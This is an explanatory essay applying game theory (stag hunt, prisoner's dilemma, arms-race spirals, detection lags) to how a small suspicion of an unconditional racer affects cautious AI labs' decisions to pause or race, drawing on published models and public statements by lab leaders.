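# How a small chance of an unconditional racer shapes the strategies of cautious AI labs

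## What is an unconditional racer, and why does the suspicion of one matter?

An unconditional racer is a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) that keeps advancing at full speed whatever its rivals do. A cautious lab prefers to pause or slow down if its rivals do, and to race if they race. The heads of several leading AI companies describe their own firms as cautious in this sense. They warn that the technology could escape human control or help people build terrible weapons, and they say they would develop it more slowly if everybody else did too, but none of them can be sure that everybody else would.

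Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like these, where the result for each party depends on what the others choose. Researchers have used it to study nuclear arms races, price wars and patent races, and more recently the competition to build powerful AI. Part of that work concerns players who follow one fixed rule whatever happens, whom economists call committed types. An unconditional racer is a committed type whose rule is to race. In some games, even a remote possibility of meeting a committed type changes how everyone else behaves.

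### A single choice between pausing and racing

Take two labs that each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to pause or to race. These are the payoffs to a cautious lab, in arbitrary units:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | 10 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 8 | 4 |

A cautious lab does best when both labs pause, because they then have time to make their systems safe. If it races alone, it gains a commercial lead but is exposed to the danger it creates. If both race, they share the danger and neither gets far ahead. Pausing alone is worst, since the lab falls behind and the danger remains. The numbers are invented, but the lab counts as cautious because it ranks the outcomes in this order.

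A lab that is certain its rival will pause does best to pause as well, since 10 beats 8. If it is certain the rival will race, it should race, since 4 beats 0. For anything in between, write q for the probability that the rival races. Pausing brings 10(1 − q) on average and racing brings 8(1 − q) + 4q, so pausing is at least as good when

10(1 − q) ≥ 8(1 − q) + 4q.

This simplifies to 2(1 − q) ≥ 4q, or q ≤ 1/3. The lab gains 2 by pausing if its rival also pauses and loses 4 if the rival races, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 4). A lab that gained more when both paused, or lost less when left behind, could tolerate a higher chance of a racing rival.

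The lab cannot see its rival's type, which in game theory means the private facts about a player, here its payoffs or commitments. The lab's prior is the probability it gives to each type before it has seen any behaviour. Suppose the prior is one percent for an unconditional racer and 99 percent for a cautious lab like itself, and that every cautious lab is sure to pause. Then q is one percent. Pausing is worth 9.9 and racing 7.96, so the lab pauses, as it would without the suspicion.

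In one equilibrium, cautious labs pause and the rare unconditional racer races. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing its strategy alone. In a second equilibrium, cautious labs race because each expects the other to race. Each gets 4, but would have got 0 by pausing. This can happen even when neither lab is an unconditional racer and both know it.

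### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and chicken

Game theorists call a game with payoffs in this order a stag hunt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two hunters who lose track of each other. Each must choose between continuing to hunt the stag, which takes two people, and settling for a hare. Both would rather share the stag, but a hunter who pursues it while the other goes after a hare gets nothing.

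Reshuffling the same four numbers produces quite different problems:

| Game | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Best reply to a pausing rival | Best reply to a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | Pause | Race |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Chicken | 8 | 10 | 0 | 4 | Race | Pause |
| Deadlock | 4 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Race | Race |

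In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a player whatever the others do, yet both players would be better off if both paused. In chicken, each side wants to yield if the other will not. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes chicken as a game of brinkmanship designed to model mutual catastrophe. It has two equilibria in which neither side randomises, and in each of them one side yields. In deadlock, racing is also dominant, but the players prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so they face no dilemma.

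A lab that chooses only once is an unconditional racer under either set of payoffs that makes racing dominant, the prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock. The difference between the two still matters for policy, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would sign an enforceable treaty, which would raise its payoff from 4 to 8, while a lab with Deadlock payoffs would refuse.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI systems, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. These pairings are useful shorthand, but which game two labs are in depends on the payoffs, and those depend on what the labs believe about the danger and the prize.

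*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, formalises this dependence for two countries. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic and military importance. In the model, exactly one of the two countries will be the first to build AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. Each country follows either a baseline course or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If both choose the same course, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c when AGI arrives, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

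Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with payoffs ordered as in a stag hunt. For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. With c at 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. With c at 24, the expected payoffs are 60 for joint restraint, 52 for accelerating alone, 36 for a mutual race and 20 for holding back alone. These are the first table's payoffs multiplied by four, plus 20, so here too a country holds back as long as it puts the chance of a racing rival at one third or less. In general, the limit is 1 − (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

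RAND's title suggests a prisoner's dilemma, and Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries design ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Their algebra allows either case, though, and nobody has measured c. They also consider a repeated game in which AGI may or may not arrive in any given round. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can then sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate for good after the first breach, provided that joint restraint is better for them than a mutual race in the meantime and AGI is not expected too soon. So a player with prisoner's dilemma payoffs is certain to race only when it chooses once, whereas a committed racer would ignore the threat and race in the repeated game too.

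The game cannot be chicken in this model, because the whole of c applies as soon as one country accelerates, and a second racer adds no danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the same idea further. If the winner takes everything and a failure by the winner ruins everyone, the catastrophe cancels out when each side compares racing with waiting, and waiting protects nobody. Whether the game is chicken therefore depends on whether a second racer makes things worse. If two labs cutting corners to keep up with each other are much more dangerous than one lab racing alone, a lab facing a racer may do better to give way, and the game is chicken.

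*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives that second lab some influence over the danger. In its model, two states compete for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and the chance of catastrophe depends on the winner's policy. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a winner that paused has none. The harm from losing control is measured relative to the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1. The model gives two thresholds for this harm when the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each will pause if the other does, which is the stag hunt again. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

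Two sensible governments could easily be on different sides of the lower threshold. A government that thinks losing control would be 1.5 times as bad as victory would be good is an unconditional racer, but it would be cautious if it put that ratio at 2. When the prize for winning is smaller or success is less certain, the thresholds fall, so a government can be less worried about losing control and still be cautious. For example, doubling the uncertainty lowers the lower threshold to about 0.8.

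### Who might be a racer

In the models above, a developer will race if it thinks the risk is small enough, even if it is neither reckless nor indifferent to other people. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms and also allows for a "crazy type" that never stops. There too, a firm develops regardless of its rival when the risk is low relative to the profit from continuing.

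Another developer may accept that the risk is serious and still value winning above everything else. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, came close to this view in September 2026 when he said that if the Chinese were to pull ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs that would suit such a player. In a single round, unsafe development yields 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while safe development yields 1 and 0.6, which is the Deadlock order. Over the whole race, a risk of ruin also builds up. Two players who are always safe get 59 each, and two who are always unsafe get 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping ruin, so mutual safety is better once the risk passes about 13 percent. A player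 who doesn't believe the risk is that high, or who looks only at the current round, still sees Deadlock.

Being behind can also turn a developer into a racer, even if it shares the leader's view of the danger. Suppose, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states followed the same policy, and that both rate the harm of losing control at 2. The leader then pauses even against a racer, while the laggard races even against a leader that has paused, because racing gives it its only real chance of winning.

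Other labs cannot stop, even if their managers want to. Investors may not tolerate an idle year, and a government may not allow one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, held its initial public offering on November 19, 2026, so its management now answers to public shareholders whose patience with a long pause is unknown. President Donald Trump has rejected calls for a pause, arguing that restrictions would give China an advantage, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Rivals would be right to treat a lab that cannot stop as a racer, even if its chief executive sincerely wants to pause.

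The last candidate is a state programme. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). American opponents of a moratorium point to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. But *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the idea that the Chinese state was racing.

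Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also deny that any actor is guaranteed to race, and they argue that one's own restraint makes a rival's racing less likely. That seems right, but a cautious lab has to deal with probabilities well short of a guarantee. At one point they revise the payoff table so that joint restraint and racing alone are both worth 3, a mutual race 1 and pausing alone 0. They note that racing is then no longer dominant, but it is still never worse than restraint. A lab with exactly those payoffs would race on the slightest suspicion, because joint restraint is worth no more to it than racing alone. They ask readers not to lean on the particular numbers, but the sizes do matter to a lab that is unsure whether its rival will race. In the first table, joint restraint beats racing alone by two points, and that margin lets a cautious lab hold back despite a small chance that its rival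 is an unconditional racer.

### What the leading labs say they would do

The best-known statements come from the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2026. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the journalist Robert Wright, describes one of them. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in the development of bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied.

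Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with Hassabis's answer that he would support a pause if everyone joined, and they present Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as agreeing with it: "I would prefer that." But in the newsletter report they draw on, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Amodei was agreeing with a milder remark Hassabis had made in a different session, that a "slightly slower pace" might be good. So in January only Hassabis had endorsed a conditional pause, while Amodei had endorsed a slower pace and added that an "enforceable agreement" binding both sides to slow down would be very hard to get.

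Transformer's Shakeel Hashim called this a prisoner's dilemma. Taken literally, Hassabis's answer fits the stag hunt better, since a lab in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would race even if everyone else paused. Amodei's word "enforceable" could fit either game. A lab might ask for an enforceable agreement in a stag hunt, where it needs only assurance that the others have stopped, or in a prisoner's dilemma, where it needs somebody to punish any lab that cheats, including itself.

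Amodei called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and went further on December 6, writing on X that "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China" would be worth doing. Amodei added that the US industry should not pause by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Amodei put the chances of China joining at "very low", "but we should try", and thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety work. Amodei considered a general slowdown more realistic, with democracies using security and export controls to constrain China, and China limiting its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, was asked about these comments and called for a global governance framework. In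 the remarks that The News International quotes, Mao neither accepted nor refused a pause.

A cautious lab would say all this, and the condition about China matches the rule in the first table, which is to pause if the other side pauses. But a cautious lab that thinks its rival is very unlikely to hold back will race, because its suspicion is far above the one-third threshold. Bessent's other remark in September followed the same reasoning: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Beijing can't easily tell a cautious America that believes this from an America that would race in any case.

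### Why one percent might still matter

The calculation that made a one percent suspicion harmless rested on the assumption that every cautious rival is sure to pause. The q in the inequality is the chance that the rival races for any reason, and fear is one of the reasons. Let p be the prior that the rival is an unconditional racer and r the chance that a cautious rival races anyway. Then

q = p + (1 − p)r.

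With p at one percent, q reaches one third when r is about 33 percent. The lab's decision depends far more on how nervous it thinks a cautious rival is than on p.

That rival has the same payoffs and must also guess the lab's type without seeing it. It may give the lab a much higher chance of being a racer than the lab thinks is fair, perhaps because of something a minister said. Or it may think the lab is cautious but worry that the lab mistakes it for a racer and will race in self-defence. Abraham and colleagues rule out such worries by assuming that both countries have the same information and see the benefits and risks alike. Without that assumption, a lab that is quite certain its rival is cautious can still have good reason to race if it believes the rival is frightened enough. How much fear a one percent chance of a racer can create depends on what each lab knows about the other's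 prior and what it thinks the other knows about its own.

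## How can a very small chance of a racer make cautious labs race?

Thomas Schelling, an American economist working on nuclear strategy, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether mutual fear alone could drive two rational players to fight when both want peace and understand their situation. His example was a burglary. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is going to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and so on. It seems that a small initial chance of shooting could grow with each step of this reasoning.

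In Schelling's first model, a small chance of attack doesn't make both sides attack. The version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) gives each side 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for attacking alone, 0 if both attack and −0.5 for being the only one attacked. Each side also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 20 percent on each side, neither chooses to attack. If it is 80 percent on even one side, both do. The threshold is 50 percent. Below it, each player can see that the other has too little reason to attack, so neither has to fear that the other will attack out of fear. The cautious lab's one-third threshold works in the same way.

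Schelling had to change his assumptions about the players to get a spiral. Nervous people become more likely to shoot as they become more frightened, and each can see that the other is nervous. In a government that decides by vote, members may be willing to attack at different levels of danger, so a majority for war becomes more likely as the danger rises. A frightened country may also set its warning system to react to weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely.

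Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied similar reasoning to international politics. In a security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis, a political scientist, used the stag hunt to show how states that all want the same outcome can fail to reach it. A hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them more likely to expect desertion, and so more likely to desert. But if everybody knows that the game is a stag hunt, it is hard to see why rational hunters would desert. Jervis partly blamed leaders who do not understand this spiral. A later model showed that leaders who understand it perfectly can be caught in it too.

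### An arms race with private costs

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two players who decide at the same moment, and only once, whether to acquire new weapons. Each has a cost of arming, c, which may be financial, political or moral. A player knows its own cost but not its rival's. The costs are independent, so a player's own cost tells it nothing about the other's. Arming alone brings a gain m, and being caught unarmed brings a loss d, which is larger than m. The payoffs to one player are:

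| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 0 | −d |
| **Player arms** | m − c | −c |

A player with a cost below m arms regardless of what its rival does. These are the dominant types, and they are rare when m is small. For players with costs between m and d, the game is a stag hunt.

Suppose a player thinks its rival will arm with probability p. Arming is worth m(1 − p) − c on average and holding back is worth −dp, so the player arms when

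c < m + p(d − m).

For the cautious lab in the earlier table, c = 6, m = 4 and d = 10, so the inequality gives p > 1/3, as before.

Now there are many possible costs, and some are only slightly above m. A player with such a cost would rather hold back if it were certain that its rival would too. But the rival may be a dominant type, and even a one percent chance of that is enough to make this player arm. Its rival can follow the same reasoning, and so must expect both the dominant types and these nearly dominant types to arm. That larger probability is enough to make players with slightly higher costs arm, which raises the probability further for players whose costs are higher still.

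Whether this process carries everybody along depends on how the costs are distributed. Write F(c) for the probability that a player's cost is c or less, and C for the highest possible cost. Baliga and Sjöström assume that C is below d, so every type would arm against a rival that was certain to arm. Their condition for an unavoidable race is

F(c) × d ≥ c for every c between 0 and C.

If this holds, both players arm with probability one in the only equilibrium, for any m above zero. Suppose instead that some types held back. There would then be a cutoff x, with types below x arming and types above x holding back. A player at the cutoff would be indifferent, so x would equal m(1 − F(x)) + dF(x). Because m is positive, x would then be greater than dF(x), which the condition rules out. The argument also works if the two players have different cutoffs.

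When m is tiny, a player with cost c arms once it thinks the chance that its rival is armed has reached about c/d. The condition therefore requires that at least 10 percent of types would arm if they saw a 10 percent chance of an armed rival, at least 40 percent would arm if they saw a 40 percent chance, and likewise for every other percentage. If only 5 percent of types would arm at a 10 percent chance, arming can stop spreading there, and for small enough m there is an equilibrium in which most types don't arm. The race is still an equilibrium too, since nobody wants to be the only one unarmed.

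This explains why the one percent was harmless when there were only two kinds of lab. The cautious labs all had the same threshold, so even if they suspected a 10 percent chance that a rival would race, only one percent of labs would race. Baliga and Sjöström make this point about an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, in which every state was either greedy or seeking security.

### The uniform example

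*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) takes its title from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that because a few people enjoy conquest, others who would be content with less have to be aggressive to survive. The paper works through a case in which every cost between 0 and C is equally likely. This time C may be above d, and players with costs above d never arm, even against an armed rival.

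If everyone with a cost below x arms, the chance that a rival arms is x/C. A player exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so

x = m + (x/C)(d − m).

Solving for x gives mC/(C + m − d). Dividing by C gives the share of types that arm:

m/(C + m − d).

This applies when C is above d. The formula reaches 100 percent at C = d, and everyone also arms when C is lower. The results for d = 1 and m = 0.01 are as follows.

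| C | Always arm | Never arm | Depends on the rival | Arm in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 50% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 0.9% | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| 1.01 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0% | 98.9% | 100% |

Fear roughly doubles the share that arms when C is 2. It multiplies that share by ten when C is 1.1 and by fifty when C is 1.01, although the share of dominant types hardly changes.

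The extra arming builds up over the rounds of reasoning. With C at 2, the dominant types are 0.5 percent of all types. Fear of them leads about another 0.25 percent to arm, fear of that group adds about 0.12 percent, and the total settles at 1 percent. Each round is about half as large as the one before because about half of all types respond to what they expect from the rival. With C at 1.1, 90 percent of types respond, so each round is 90 percent as large as the last and the rounds add up to ten times the first. The fear spreads through the players whose choices depend on the rival, who correspond to the cautious labs, and stops with the players who never arm.

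Changing m makes the comparison fairer because it can hold the share of racers fixed. If C is 2 and m is 0.02, dominant types make up 1 percent of all types and 2 percent arm. If C is 1.01 and m is 0.01, dominant types still make up about 1 percent, but 50 percent arm. If they saw a 10 percent chance that the other lab would arm, about 6 percent of types in the first population would arm, compared with about 11 percent in the second. So to judge how much danger a possible racer creates, a lab would learn more from counting the labs close to racing than from counting the racers.

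### Beliefs about beliefs

Each round is a step in a chain of beliefs. A nearly dominant player arms because the rival may be a dominant type. The next player arms because the rival may be nearly dominant and may believe that this player is a dominant type. With C at 0.9, everyone arms after 25 rounds, counting the first. The most peaceful type would arm only if it put the chance of an armed rival at about 90 percent. It ends up certain that the rival will arm, even though both players know that nearly 99 percent of types would prefer mutual restraint.

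Real decision-makers may not reason through 25 steps. Schelling remarked that a player can extend such a chain of estimates only as far as time and "intellectual stamina" allow. If everyone stopped after three rounds and assumed that all remaining types would hold back, fewer than 4 percent would arm. The certain race therefore seems less likely among people meeting for the first time. But a player may arm without reasoning its way to the equilibrium, simply because it has seen races before and expects another.

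Historians have often explained wars by mutual fear, including the Peloponnesian War and the First World War. Baliga and Sjöström use both as illustrations, but concede that explanations of wars' origins rest on subjective readings of history. Most of the rulers concerned probably acted from a mixture of fear, greed and honour. Jervis offers a smaller example, a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building, but never mentioned the case where neither did. He may have been so sure Russia would build that he saw no point in considering that case, or he may just have wanted the railway.

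### Small doubts about a shared danger

*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) compares its approach with global games, another way economists have shown that small doubts can select one equilibrium. In the original version of global games, by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, the players' payoffs depend on a shared factor, and each player sees only a slightly inaccurate estimate of it.

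For AI labs, the common factor could be how dangerous the technology is. Suppose, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues, that racing is dominant when the danger is low, pausing is dominant when it is high, and the labs are in a stag hunt in between. Each lab has its own estimate of the danger and knows that its rival's is close but not identical. A lab whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff between racing and pausing cannot tell whether its rival's estimate is slightly higher or lower, so it puts the chance that its rival races at about one half. When the errors in the estimates are small, a lab therefore races if a one-half chance of a racing rival would be enough to make it race, and pauses otherwise.

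In a global game, the cautious lab in the earlier table races because its threshold is only one third, even though both labs prefer a joint pause and each has a very good idea of what the other wants. A lab that could tolerate a 60 percent suspicion that its rival will race would pause. The race in the 2004 model can also draw in players who would need to be 90 percent sure that their rival is armed before arming themselves.

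A global game assumes little uncertainty and closely related payoffs, while the 2004 model assumes a lot of uncertainty and unrelated payoffs. In *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games*, Morris and Shin treat such results together, as consequences of differences among the players. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that either enough private uncertainty or enough correlation can leave only one equilibrium. So even if one kind of doubt doesn't lead a cautious lab to race, the other may.

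### Do AI labs fit the assumptions?

Independent costs are the least realistic assumption for AI labs. They face the same technology and many of the same customers, and a discovery that makes racing more attractive to one probably makes it more attractive to the others. Baliga and Sjöström find that this correlation can make racing more or less likely, so it does not remove the danger. A lab that is close to racing will suspect that its rival is too, which makes the fear worse. A lab that firmly favours a pause has reason to think its rival is less likely to race, and if some types would pause whatever their rivals did, a benign spiral can start among the types closest to them.

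What the labs know about one another matters more. The 2004 result holds only if possible costs are widely spread. Suppose d is 1 and each player is 99 percent sure that the other's cost is close to 0.5. Then at most one percent of types would have costs below 0.4, far fewer than the 40 percent the condition requires, and for small enough m there is an equilibrium in which nearly everyone holds back. Two labs that understood each other's finances, fears and ambitions well could still pause even if each had a one percent doubt about the other.

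Public statements don't provide that knowledge. Demis Hassabis's answer about a conditional pause indicated how he ranked the outcomes, but not how much suspicion would make Google DeepMind race. Players in the 2004 model race even though they know their rival almost certainly has stag-hunt preferences, because they don't know how strong those preferences are.

A race may be avoidable if just one side is well understood. Baliga and Sjöström show that the spread cannot start if one player's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on. In the uniform case with C at 0.9, everyone arms. If one player's cost became common knowledge before the choice, there would be an equilibrium in which, whenever that cost was above about 0.02, the player held back and so did every type of its rival except the dominant ones. Both would hold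 back about 97 percent of the time. The race would still be an equilibrium, so the players would also have to expect restraint from each other. Privately learning that a rival is cautious helps less, because the rival may not know that it has been found out and may still be afraid. Baliga and Sjöström also find that messages that don't themselves affect payoffs can make a race unlikely when dominant types are rare enough.

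The problem is worse because there are more than two leading labs. Suppose there are five, and a lab that pauses suffers the full loss d if any of the other four races, while a lab that races gains m only if nobody else does. In the mildest case in the table, with C at 2, 1 percent of types armed. With four rivals, the chance that at least one is a dominant type is about 2 percent, instead of 0.5 percent with a single rival. Each early round of fear then adds nearly twice as many types as the one before, and the spread continues until about 46 percent of types race. That share would be lower if the loss depended on how many labs raced. Still, a small group is safer than a pair only if its members know much more about one another.

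### Choosing more than once

Labs repeatedly make decisions about training and releasing models, so a lab that races can expect a response. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, repeats the uniform game indefinitely. In one equilibrium, players hold back until somebody arms, and from then on everyone arms except the types that never do. This equilibrium holds if players are patient enough to value a payoff in the next period more than half as much as the same payoff now.

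In this equilibrium, a player whose choice depends on what its rival does will never arm first. Arming might protect it from a dominant type, but would probably start a race with a rival that did not intend to arm. Even some dominant types hold back, because they too prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In the population with C at 1.1, 9 percent of types armed when players chose only once. If each period is worth 90 percent as much as the one before, Balsgaard's formula implies that about 0.2 percent arm first, or roughly a fifth of the dominant types.

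Types that never arm reassure everyone else in the single choice, but in the repeated game they tempt dominant types, who may be able to arm without any response. When C is 2, half of all types never arm, and nearly three fifths of the dominant types arm first. Balsgaard concludes that a state that gives up nuclear weapons should say it would reconsider if others acquired them.

Balsgaard cites the slow spread of nuclear weapons as evidence for the repeated game. In the 1960s, experts predicted 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were only nine in 2015. This counts against a simple spiral in which every frightened state arms itself. It is weaker evidence for Balsgaard's explanation, because treaties and domestic politics could have produced the same number.

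Repetition helps AI labs less if a rival is an unconditional racer, because threats can deter some of Balsgaard's dominant types but not an unconditional racer. A cautious lab may still do better to wait, since it suffers only one bad period if it meets a racer, while racing first would turn every cautious rival against it. But this assumes that the lab can survive one bad period. If it expects the next round of training to decide the whole contest, it will have no later chance to respond, and its choice is the same as if the labs chose only once.

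The assumption of simultaneous choice fails for a similar reason. Jervis pointed out that a player who can withstand being exploited for a while doesn't have to act on a suspicion and can wait to see what the other does. Whether an AI lab can wait depends on the detection lag, which is the time it takes to learn that a rival has stopped or sped up, and on how far the lab can fall behind in that time. Fudenberg and Koh include such a lag in their model of two firms, where the outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other.

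Jervis recounts that, in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive a temporary Soviet lead. The programme's advocates thought that if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." An AI lab that believes a few months' lead will be decisive is in the same position as the advocates. Even if it could detect a rival's acceleration within weeks, it would have little reason to wait for that evidence before racing.

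## How much does the same suspicion matter when a pause can be seen and answered?

In the arms-race model, players choose once and simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other's choice. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two labs that develop their technology over time and can learn that the other has stopped. A lab that stops may therefore lead its rival to stop too. Here, a one percent chance of an unconditional racer does much less harm, and cautious labs are certain to race forever only if each thinks the other is very probably a racer.

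The labs start at the same point and advance at the same speed until they stop, and a lab that stops cannot restart. While either lab is still developing, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both labs' profits. The disaster hazard, λ, is the rate at which this happens. A hazard of 1 a year means an average wait of one year and a 63 percent chance of disaster within the first year. Only the more advanced lab affects the hazard, so a lab that stops alone does not reduce it. Once both have stopped, the hazard falls to zero and each lab keeps earning profits from the technology it has already built.

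### When each lab sees the other stop at once

Suppose that each lab learns immediately when the other stops, and that both know neither is an unconditional racer. Each lab compares the hazard with how fast its own progress would raise its profits if its rival stood still. While that rate is above the hazard, the lab keeps developing even if its rival has stopped. Once the hazard is higher, the lab prefers to stop if its rival does.

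When two labs are equally advanced, no equilibrium takes the technology past the point where the hazard begins to exceed the growth in profits. If one lab stops there, the other sees this and stops too, because it has nothing to gain by continuing alone. Each lab can therefore end the race by stopping, and prefers to do so. The argument also works for more than two labs, because each lab that stops knows that the others will see it and that the last one left will want to stop.

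The ceiling can still be dangerously high. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two labs divide a market. Progress raises the market's value to a lab at a rate of 30 percent, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 40 percent. If each lab always gets half the market, both stop after about 1.0 units of time, and the chance of a disaster by then is 22 percent. If better technology also wins a larger share, a lab that is level with its rival gains from progress at a rate of 80 percent. The ceiling is then about 3.5 units of time, and if both labs go that far, the chance of a disaster by then is 78 percent. Neither lab suspects the other of being a racer, so the extra danger comes from competition alone.

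### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then add a detection lag. A lab learns of its rival's stop after a random delay that averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. The news is always true, but a lab that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news has not arrived yet.

The exact results come from a simple case with constant rates. A lab's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Labs discount future profits at rate r. The hazard is larger than α, so both labs are cautious. They start at the ceiling, and each wants to stop now if the other does.

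The paper's main example sets r at 0.1, λ at 1, α at 0.5 and β at 0.25. Fudenberg and Koh attach no unit of time to these numbers, but they are easiest to read as yearly rates. They break one of the paper's stated conditions, that r should be larger than α − β, but the formulas below don't need it as long as λ is larger than α. With ω at 0.5, news takes two years on average. A lab that is level with its rival and now earns a profit of 1 a year can then expect the following:

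| What happens | Value to the lab | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the lab races until it hears | W = (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ − α) | 5.45 |
| The lab stops first, and the rival stops when it hears | S = (1 + ω/r)/(ω + r + λ + β) | 3.24 |
| Both labs race for ever | R = 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The lab stops, and the rival never does | S₀ = 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |

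Racing forever is worth little because the disaster is certain to come eventually. In the formula for R, the discount rate and the hazard reduce the value of future profits, while profit growth at α − β partly offsets this. If a lab stops first, its profits shrink at rate β while its rival races on. At rate ω, the rival learns of the pause and stops too, which leaves the lab with a safe stream of profits worth 1/r for each unit it still earns. A lab that waits to verify has the same chance of reaching safety, and its profits grow at rate α in the meantime.

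Stopping first is better than an endless race when S is larger than R. Multiplying out the two fractions and cancelling gives

ω > rα/(λ − α + β).

In the example the right-hand side is 1/15, so a lab would stop first even if its rival took almost fifteen years to notice. With a delay that long, disaster would come before the rival noticed about fifteen times out of sixteen. Stopping first is still worth the risk because a patient lab values a safe future so highly and an endless race so little. A less patient lab, or one with more to gain from its own progress, would need its rival to notice sooner.

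If ω is below 1/15, endless racing is an equilibrium even when both labs are cautious and know it. Above 1/15, both labs stop eventually in every equilibrium, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they are in a war of attrition. With a two-year lag, the lab that stops second gets 5.45 and the lab that stops first gets 3.24.

When news travels faster, a lab gains less by stopping second. With ω at 100, the average lag is under four days, and stopping second is worth only about 0.07 more than stopping first, while each year of joint delay lowers each lab's payoff by about 7.5. Fudenberg and Koh prove a general limit on how far labs can go past the ceiling when news is fast enough. Here the limit is an average of 0.18 years, which keeps the chance of disaster below about 16 percent.

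### A rival that may never stop

Each lab may now be an unconditional racer, independently of the other. Fudenberg and Koh call a cautious lab "rational". Their results depend on the odds ℓ that a rival is cautious, which is the chance that it is cautious divided by the chance that it is a racer. A one percent chance of a racer makes ℓ equal to 99, and an even chance makes it 1. In their draft of July 31, 2026, they called this belief about the rival "trust". In the August 17 version they call it "perceived rationality", but still describe the results as zones of low, medium and high trust.

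A lab that expects its rival to keep racing until it hears news can stop first. If the rival is cautious, the lab gets S, and if the rival is a racer, it gets S₀. Stopping first is at least as good as racing for ever when

(ℓS + S₀)/(1 + ℓ) ≥ R, or ℓ ≥ (R − S₀)/(S − R).

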